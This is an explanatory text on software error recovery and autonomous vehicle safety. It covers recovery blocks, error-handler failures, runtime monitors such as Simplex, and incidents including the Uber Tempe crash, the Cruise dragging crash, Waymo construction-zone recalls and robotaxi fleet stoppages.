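A program can also save its important data at intervals and return to the last saved copy when it detects an error. This loses less work than a full restart. It suits errors that arose after the last save, but if the saved data was already wrong, the program will restore the error. The program also can't undo anything that has happened outside the computer, such as a dose of radiation already delivered.

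Programs that exchange messages can also force one another back to earlier and earlier states, a problem that researchers at Newcastle University named the domino effect in a 1975 paper. Suppose the lift's motor task goes back to a point before it received a message from the door task. The door task must then go back to before it sent that message. If this cancels an earlier message it sent to the motor task, the motor task must go back further still. In a retrospective on that paper, Randell and Xu (2025) explain that a single error could in this way make several programs lose all their ability to recover. The group's remedy, called a conversation, makes the programs save and restore their states together.

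Like a retry, returning to a saved state does not cure a repeatable defect. The Newcastle group therefore combined it with design diversity in the recovery block. Lecture slides on *Backward error recovery* set out how it works:

1. The program saves the values of the variables that the block may change.
2. It runs the first version of the code.
3. An acceptance test checks the result. If the result passes, the program leaves the block.
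4. If the result fails, or the version doesn't finish, the program restores the saved values and runs the next version.
5. If no version passes, it reports an error.

Unlike a majority vote, this method needs only one version to run at a time, and it can work with two versions instead of three. But there must be enough time to run the second version, and the acceptance test must be good.

Suppose the first version is wrong once in 1,000 runs, the test catches 90% of its wrong results, and the second version fails on one in ten of the inputs on which the first fails. The test misses an error in 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all runs. In another 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00009, the test catches the first version's error but the second version fails too. The block therefore fails in 0.00019 of runs, or about one in 5,300. Even a perfect second version would reduce this only to one in 10,000, because the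 second version runs only when the test detects an error. Developers may gain more by improving the test than by improving the second version.

### Carrying on or stopping

Sometimes the program can discard the bad value and continue with an estimate, but this works only if it has correctly identified which value is bad. This approach suits a brief sensor fault in a vehicle that can't stop, and it is close to what the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended.

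In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land an uncrewed spacecraft on the Moon. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, its measured altitude rose sharply. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the software treated the sensor as faulty because the measurement differed too much from the software's own estimate. It rejected the sensor's altitude readings from then on. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then apparently fell.

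The company had added the filter to keep the lander stable if the hardware failed. It had also changed the landing site after a major design review, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The Qantas A330's software erred in the opposite way by accepting data from a faulty unit again after 1.2 seconds. No waiting time suits both cases. A safer rule would use independent evidence to determine which value is wrong. For the lander, this might have been a terrain map or a second kind of altitude measurement.

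Stopping is the best response to an unknown fault if the system has a safe state to stop in. A lift, for example, can stay at its floor, and a railway signal can turn red. Stopping suits every kind of fault, including ones the designer didn't anticipate, as long as the part that stops the system still works.

NATS (2023) defended its software for stopping when it could not find a valid route through UK airspace, because continuing could have passed wrong data to a controller. The company also told the review panel that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one flight plan or many. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure.

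The panel accepted that the service had remained safe but thought the system should have set the bad flight plan aside. The manufacturer had objected that losing a message could corrupt later updates about the same flight, but the system could have held those updates too and alerted an engineer while it kept processing other flights. It could still have stopped if several plans had failed in quick succession. NATS conceded that removing the one message would have been better.

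### Mishandled errors in data systems

Individual accidents can't show how often software's response to an error makes things worse. The best-known figures come from a 2014 paper by Yuan, Luo and colleagues. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data across many computers. None of the five was safety-critical, but all were designed to keep working when a component failed.

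Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the less serious failures.

Many of the mistakes were in the error handler, the code that runs after the software detects an error. In 17 of the catastrophic failures (35%), the mistake was trivial. Twelve handlers ignored the error or only logged it. Four shut down the whole system because they treated many kinds of error as one fatal kind. One, which contained little more than a "TODO" note, disabled a group of 4,000 computers. In another 11 failures (23%), any test that ran every line of the handler would have exposed the mistake. Simple tests or reviews could therefore have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

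The remaining mishandled errors were harder to foresee. In one, a computer with faulty memory read stored files, and nearly all of them looked corrupt. It reported this to the coordinating computer, which marked the files as permanently lost without checking them, although they were intact. As with the lunar lander, the fault was somewhere other than where the designers had provided for one.

Retries can also make a failure worse. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2011 Amazon Web Services outage in which computers that could not find storage space kept searching for it, adding to the overload that had started the problem. A program can reduce this risk by waiting longer after each failed attempt. Retries would also have had limited value in the 198 failures, since 74% of them were certain to recur after the same sequence of events.

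The 92% figure is less surprising than it looks, because if a system can survive any single fault, a total failure usually means that its recovery went wrong. The study also gives little evidence of how often handlers fail overall, because errors that the software handled correctly did not lead to failure reports. The sample contains only 48 catastrophic failures, 21 of them from one system. The 58% figure is more useful because it shows how many of these failures could have been prevented by simple means.

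It is unclear how well these proportions apply to safety-critical software, which usually goes through stricter testing. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of IBM's MVS operating system, in which faulty recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones. *CatchAll* (2026), a paper on using language models to handle exceptions, lists later research on cloud services, Android apps and embedded systems, but gives no comparable figures for accidents. The closest figure for safety-critical software is probably Prokop's for aerospace incidents that involved missing code, but it covers more than error handlers, so it can't confirm the 92%.

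### Testing the error handlers

Error handlers get little testing partly because they rarely run. A test of 5,000 runs may cover the rest of the program thoroughly, but if an error occurs once in 1,000 runs, its handler will run only about five times. If the handler works all five times, the same reasoning that gave the 4,600 tests for Sizewell B shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 45% of the time.

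Developers also give handlers less thought, and new features often take priority as a deadline approaches. Yuan and colleagues found several empty handlers with comments saying the error could never happen. One of these errors could happen if a number overflowed, and ignoring it could have lost data. Other programmers did not know what might cause an error, and one had written "Ask God not me." The tool the researchers wrote to find bad handlers also found five empty ones in its own code.

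Fault injection tests error handlers by causing errors on purpose. A tester might disconnect a sensor, flip a bit in memory or make a request for storage fail. Injecting an error 5,000 times runs its handler 5,000 times, however rare the error is in service. The tester can then check whether the system recovered and whether it did any harm in the process.

Injecting errors at random is not always enough. Developers of some systems in the 2014 study already used fault injection, which presumably missed the reported failures. Many of these failures needed an unusual series of events before the error could do serious damage, and 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and designing a test that reaches it. Researchers have also used fuzzing to test error handlers, as in *HuntFUZZ* (2024).

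Static analysis can find the simplest mistakes in error handlers. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that found 121 new bugs and 379 doubtful practices in nine systems, along with 115 false alarms. They estimated that it could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in the language it could analyze. It would not have flagged Ariane's handler, which did what the specification required.

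Fault injection tests can also rest on the designer's assumption about causes. Ariane 5's engineers simulated equipment failures and the recovery from them, but they used software models in place of the real measuring units, partly because they could simulate failures only with a model. If a tester makes one unit fail, the main computer switches to the other and the design appears to work. To expose the flaw, a tester would have had to make both units raise the same exception, or feed the real units simulated data from Ariane 5's trajectory.

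## Why autonomous vehicles fail: programming errors, missing requirements and learned components

The software in Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 followed rules that people had written, even where the rules were wrong. Self-driving cars also rely on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian in a camera image, so engineers train a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, on labelled images. A training program adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels.

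Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital lift replaces the weight sensor with a camera and a network trained to estimate loads from photographs. The lift could now start while overloaded for three reasons. A programmer might store a correct estimate of 2,600 kg in a variable too small to hold it, which is an ordinary programming error. A porter might hang a coat over the camera, and the lift might go on using its last estimate because nobody specified what it should do when the camera is blocked. Or the network might estimate 900 kg for a scanner under a dust sheet, which never appeared in its training photographs. In that last case the estimate is wrong even though the code runs as built and the requirement is clear.

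The wrong estimate is still a systematic fault, because every lift with that network will produce the same estimate from the same photograph, and replacing the camera won't change it. Khlaaf argues that safety methods based on the random failure of parts therefore suit learned systems even less than they suit ordinary software.

It is harder to say that adequate effort would have removed a fault in a neural network, because nobody can point to one wrong number among its millions the way a reviewer can point to an eight-bit variable. Developers also release networks knowing that the networks will sometimes be wrong, and Khlaaf mentions an argument that this weakness may be inherent in how people currently build them. Developers can still be at fault for such failures, because they can find out where a network tends to go wrong and avoid relying on it there. The lift's manufacturer, for example,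 could have kept the mechanical switch under the floor.

### When nothing malfunctions

The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. A separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases in which everything works as designed but the car is still dangerous. It calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality" and distinguishes two ways in which the intended function can fall short. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as the missing instruction about a covered camera. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit of a sensor or algorithm, such as the network's poor estimate of a covered scanner. Like a dormant defect, either one does harm only when the car meets conditions that trigger it.

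The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can deal with a known hazard by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and test drives, then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, because they can't show that they have found them all.

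ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers training data in more detail. It treats a dataset rather like a component, with its own requirements, checks and maintenance. The lift's developers would have to write down which kinds of load the photographs must include, check the weights on the labels and look for missing cases. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews within three years, so it is too early to treat it as settled practice. A 2025 technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems.

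Much of this guidance arrived after the first driverless cars. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2019 survey of 129 people and notes that guidelines specifically for autonomous systems appeared several years later. So it is difficult to say what counted as adequate effort for a self-driving car in, say, 2018.

### Defects in driving and drone software

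Open-source projects give some idea of the ordinary programming errors in autonomous vehicles. In 2020 Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs in Autoware and in Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Wrongly implemented algorithms caused about 28% of the bugs and wrong configuration about 27%. The planning software, which chooses the car's path, had more bugs than the perception software, which interprets the sensor data.

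In 2021, Wang and colleagues did a similar study of 569 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two programs that fly drones. They identified eight types of bug particular to drones, including wrong limits on values, arithmetic mistakes and badly chosen parameters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, in a larger successor to the driving study. Path planning and configuration were still prominent, along with the way data passes through the program.

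These studies don't show that programming errors cause most failures of autonomous vehicles, because they looked for bugs that developers had reported or corrected in the code. If a developer improves a network by adding photographs of covered scanners to its training data, there may be no code change to count. The samples also come from public projects, while companies that carry passengers mostly keep their code and bug reports private.

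Tests of unusual conditions are also difficult to write. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues cite earlier research by Nikora and others, who found it easier to work out the expected results for normal operation than for abnormal conditions.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

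The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 45 mph, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle and back. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to tell that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The investigators found that the system had not been designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

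Human design decisions contributed to the failure, even though the changing labels look like the mistakes of a learned component. Developers had decided that the software should discard an object's history when its label changed, and they had not accounted for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Better training might have kept the label steady, but software that stored the object's past positions could have predicted the danger without identifying the object.

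People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this situation was easy to foresee, unlike the light, one-sided touchdown at Warsaw. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. An operator can make up for a missing requirement only while watching the road, so Uber relied on her attention much as Boeing relied on pilots' quick reactions.

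### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driverless taxis because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo described 13 such events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

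Waymo attributed the problem to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a performance insufficiency. The wrong priority is closer to a flaw in the specification, although a car's planning software can also learn its priorities from data. Waymo did not say which explanation applied to each Bay Area event, and left the cause section of the form blank.

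The title of NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes the behaviour directly. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson says instead that the company had "identified an area of improvement". That article's title and the web title of ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) both attribute the recall to a "software glitch". FOX6's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) links to a story that uses "glitch" for an earlier Waymo recall. By contrast, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the software "repeatedly failed to recognize" closures.

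The Los Angeles station reported that all the recalled vehicles had the "technological glitch". The filing also gives the share with the defect as 100%, but a problem in every car is a systematic fault, which is a good reason not to call it a glitch. The regulator's wording is better because it describes what the car might do.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. According to the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive without a person had the update.

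The entries started again in the autumn, with eight more events between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These presumably include the incident in which three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates to 5 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, according to a new company filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

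California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then announced a recall of 4,488 vehicles but had no final remedy at the time. The company attributed the entries to "unusual circumstances" (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), although it had reported 24 of them since April.

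### Cars that noticed and still did the wrong thing

Three other Waymo recalls suggest that better recognition would not be enough. In December 2025 the company recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). The third recall, in November, followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer.

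In each case the car responded to the hazard at first and then seems to have stopped giving it enough weight. The collision at the intersection resembles the Tempe crash, where the software lost useful information about Herzberg each time her label changed. A human driver who loses sight of a police officer behind a van doesn't assume that the officer has gone. Designers can require the same of the software, whatever method they use to recognise the officer.

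The school bus recall also raises doubts about how Waymo checks its fixes. Even if the company could not have foreseen the first failure, it could be expected to test the fix thoroughly. In November 2026 NHTSA began asking whether the software update had failed to solve the problem, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

### Are rare situations unavoidable?

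A driver can meet an enormous variety of unusual situations. Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, points out that lanes, cones and signs in construction zones can change quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each arises on average once in 10 million miles. The chance that test cars fail to meet a particular kind in m miles is about

e^(−m / 10,000,000)

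After 10 million miles, the developers would still not have met about 368 of the 1,000 kinds. After 30 million miles, about 50 would remain, and one of them would arise every 200,000 miles. A fleet of 3,871 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would therefore meet one of them about twice a day.

This is a strong argument that developers can't remove every dangerous situation by test driving, but it is less convincing as an excuse for missing a particular one. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, and Waymo's filing describes the Phoenix zones as pre-planned, so the company did not have to wait for a car to encounter them.

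Makers also choose where and when their cars operate. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which might exclude freeways, heavy rain or certain cities. Khlaaf wants developers to define these limits before they assess a system's risks, because otherwise there are too many situations to assess. Waymo has changed its limits quickly when it had to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) refers to operational changes on 20 April, the day an empty car encountered a flooded road. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets after California's ban.

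This reply is strongest after the first event, because a maker can't exclude a hazard it doesn't know about. It is especially strong for a fleet that shares one program, because the cars tend to repeat the same mistake. Twelve of the 13 events in the June filing happened on two days. Similarly, in December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a second Waymo hit the same truck minutes later. Human drivers also make mistakes at construction sites, but seven drivers are less likely to make the same one on the same day.

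Tighter limits, such as a freeway ban, would put some passengers back into more dangerous cars if driverless cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. Whether Waymo's cars are safer there is uncertain, because most of the published evidence comes from other roads.

### What the crash rates show

Waymo's figures up to September 2025 cover about 127 million driverless miles and show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the company would expect from average human drivers in the same areas. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure that Rivers repeats without giving the mileage. The California State Assembly says Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in that state since 2023.

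Waymo did the comparison itself, and human crash rates are difficult to match to the same streets and conditions. But the difference is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. Waymo's cars are very likely safer than the average driver on the roads where it collected the data.

There is less evidence for freeways, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so nearly all of the 127 million miles must have come from ordinary streets. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane events behind the November recall, so those events would not have raised its crash rate, even though workers might have been in the lanes.

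Deaths are too rare for 127 million miles to show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the testing rule for failure-free runs, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and every major software update weakens the case for counting the earlier miles. Showing the same for less common groups of road users would take even more miles. A low overall crash rate is little evidence of how the cars behave around children. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

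Other companies have much less evidence. California's permit holders together logged about 4.2 million miles of driverless testing in the year to November 2025. Even if none of those cars had a serious crash, the same rule would show only that such crashes happen less often than about once in 1.4 million miles, a rate human drivers already meet easily.

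## How autonomous systems detect trouble and fall back

When a car's software fails, the usual backup is a human driver, as in Uber's test car in Tempe. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it has to detect its own errors and reach a safe state. The hospital lift is safe if it stays at its floor, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a freeway is still in danger.

When a car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

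### Monitors for learned components

A learned component usually gives no sign that it is wrong. When the lift's network wrongly estimates that a scanner under a dust sheet weighs 900 kg, the number looks like any correct estimate. Designers therefore add runtime monitors, which check a component's outputs while the system runs.

Some monitors compare readings from different kinds of sensor. A car's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may detect something solid 20 metres ahead while the camera software detects an empty road. At least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also misses anything that both fail to detect. For example, the car's body can block the lidar's view of a person against the bumper, and the person may also be too close for the camera software to recognise.

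Other monitors estimate whether an input is unlike the training data. One method trains several networks separately and compares their answers. If they estimate 900, 1,700 and 2,600 kg for the same photograph, the photograph is probably unfamiliar. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues note in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that such methods can flag doubtful outputs but cannot guarantee safety. Networks that learned from the same photographs may all make the same mistake, such as estimating 900 kg for the covered scanner. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also stop the lift for more harmless photographs.

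A physical plausibility check relies on facts that don't depend on training. For example, a pedestrian three metres away cannot vanish, and a car with spinning wheels should be moving at a matching speed. The check can work without identifying the object, but it would not detect an error that placed a pedestrian a metre too far to the left. It can also reject correct data, as the ispace lander's filter did above the crater.

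### A simple controller in reserve

An arrangement called Simplex, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, does not need to know why a complex controller is wrong. It adds a second controller simple enough for engineers to verify, and works like this:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as keeping the same speed.
2. A monitor predicts the state the car would be in at the next check.
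3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the car carries out the proposed action.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) and the simple controller can only brake, at 6 m/s². The car needs

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

to stop. If it is 15 metres from a parked lorry, it hasn't hit anything yet, but the simple controller can no longer save it. If the monitor checks every half second, the car travels 7.5 metres between checks. The simple controller therefore has to take over at the first check when the lorry is less than 26.25 metres away, because by the next check the gap would be under 18.75.

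Detecting the lorry half a second late is expensive. If it is 20 metres away and the car brakes at once, the car stops with 1.25 metres to spare. After a delay of half a second, only 12.5 metres remain, and the car hits the lorry at

√(15² − 2 × 6 × 12.5) ≈ 8.7 m/s

which is more than half its original speed.

Simplex differs from running separately written versions of the same program because its simple controller only has to stop the car safely, while the complex one has to drive it across a city. But the monitor still needs the lorry's position, and if it relies on the same network that failed to detect the lorry, it will fail to detect it too.

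### Synergistic Simplex

An earlier design, Perception Simplex, gives the monitor its own way to find obstacles, a geometric method that groups lidar measurements into solid objects. The method can't distinguish a lorry from a wall, but its developers worked out how tall an object must be, at a given distance, for detection to be certain. The range of certain detection also limits how fast the car can safely drive. In one example, detection is certain only within 20 metres and takes up to half a second, so the car must drive no faster than 12.8 m/s.

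Perception Simplex often brakes unnecessarily because it cannot determine which obstacles are in the car's lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use lane markings found by the learned software. Safety standards normally forbid such dependence on an unverified component, but Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the lane detector works and faults cannot spread between it and the learned obstacle detector. They argue that requiring a working lane detector is acceptable because a car without one may drift into oncoming traffic anyway. The new design can also send an obstacle's position to the planning software, which can then try to steer around it before the monitor brakes.

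The researchers tested the monitor's use of lane markings in a driving simulator, in clear daylight, on a road with a parked obstacle and no traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned software's actions on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each of two scenarios. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in every run with the learned software alone and in none with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was beside the lane, there were no collisions, but the car finished the route in one run with Perception Simplex and seven with Synergistic Simplex. In a separate test of the link to the planning software, the car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs because it changed lanes early enough.

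Ten runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 26% per run. The case for safety therefore rests on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. These assumptions suit a freeway with separated directions better than a city street, and they exclude anyone crossing the road, as Elaine Herzberg was. In the simulator tests, the same learned model also detected both the lane markings and the obstacles. Glare or an odd road surface could plausibly make it misread both at once, and then the guarantee would not apply.

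### Safe driving to the wrong place

A car can avoid every obstacle and still go where it shouldn't, as Waymo's cars did when they entered closed freeway lanes. Tsai and Hariri tested a monitor for this kind of error in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They gave a simulated car required checkpoints, restricted areas and a limited fuel budget, and corrupted its high-level commands so that it might skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much fuel. They tested six methods in 108 runs each, with the same traffic and faults for every method.

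The car completed 44% of its missions both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only for immediate driving dangers and detected none of the corrupted commands. The new monitor simulated each command several steps ahead and rejected it if the car would become unsafe or unable to finish its mission. This raised the completion rate to 73%. When the monitor simulated only one step ahead, the rate was 52%, because it detected many problems too late.

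The fallback took over in all 30 of the new monitor's failed runs, but it could only slow down and keep to its lane, which was not enough in dense traffic. Better detection would have helped little in most of these runs. The monitor also rejected about 8% of workable commands in fault-free runs when it looked four steps ahead.

The simulation gave its monitor a large advantage over a real car by supplying the exact locations of the restricted areas. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to detect that a lane was closed, and a monitor with the same wrong information would not have stopped them from entering it.

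### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan struck a woman who was crossing against the signal and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman, an expert witness in the Toyota case, used a partly redacted report commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next.

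The woman entered the car's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, when it was travelling at 8.2 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in 5.6 metres, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and had barely slowed when it hit her. The software had lost track of her after the Nissan struck her. It braked as a sensible precaution because something unidentified was in the road.

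The car ran over her and stopped. Its collision software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the program was supposed to pull out of the traffic lane. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off with the woman trapped underneath. It had requested remote help but did not wait for an answer. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Koopman, it might have continued for 100 feet if a monitor had not detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. The monitor did not detect the person underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

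The investigators found no hardware or software failure, which implies a narrow definition of failure. Cruise employees called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) replies that a collision can quite foreseeably throw a pedestrian into another lane. Even if nobody could have foreseen this sequence, the designers could have made the car stay still after any collision that might involve a person, until someone had checked. That rule would have prevented the dragging even though the software had misjudged the impact.

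San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads, and Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the quick pull-over in response. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise eventually stopped operating, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

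### Waiting for help in a power cut

Two years after Cruise's car moved without waiting for help, Waymo's cars in San Francisco caused trouble by waiting for it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

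The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The company had to retrieve the other cars or leave them to the emergency services. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark lights.

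Those stops still did harm. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose each car in a hypothetical fleet of 500 asks one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all takes 250 minutes of work an hour, or about four assistants. If a power cut makes every car ask once every two minutes, the same fleet needs 125. Hiring a few extra people wouldn't solve this, because all the cars need help at the same time.

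Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Traffic lights had been failing since noon, so Waymo could have suspended its service before 5:55 p.m. But the design also contributed, because the cars depended on people who might all be busy. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not has arguably failed to reach a minimal risk condition.

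### Fleet-wide stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

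A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, so they stopped where they were, as their minimal-risk strategy required. This would explain why so many stopped at once. One passenger also said that customer service had blamed a network fault. But Baidu had still not disclosed the cause when it resumed limited service in Wuhan four months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

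After the stoppage, China suspended new permits for cars without human backup and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews (Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026)). It began authorising robotaxis again in July.

Waymo had another stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the cars idled in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the streets for hours. No one has identified a software defect that the cars shared, but they were all stuck in the same traffic.

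### Planning for many cars at once

Stopping the car and calling for help suits a fault that affects only one car, such as a failed sensor, because an assistant is probably free, the network is probably working and other traffic can get around. A fault shared by many cars can remove all of these advantages. If the report about lost contact in Wuhan is right, Baidu's rule had the same weakness as Ariane 5's instruction to shut down a unit after any exception. Both rules made sense for one faulty unit but were disastrous when every unit stopped for the same reason.

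China has since drafted a mandatory standard that would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, 凤凰网 reports. In San Francisco, Smith notes, a wider loss of phone service would have left Waymo's cars with no remote help. A car that loses contact could finish a short stretch of road and park out of traffic. It would need enough working sensors and computing power to do so, which is one reason to give the fallback its own equipment.

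Whether a car should wait for a person's confirmation depends on how many cars are likely to need it at once. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and usually involve one car, so a person can check before the car moves, as should have happened with Cruise's car. If the network is down, the car can stay still. A dark traffic light may affect hundreds of cars together, so they need a rule they can follow without confirmation, and Waymo's cars often should not have needed to wait for a person. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there request confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff.

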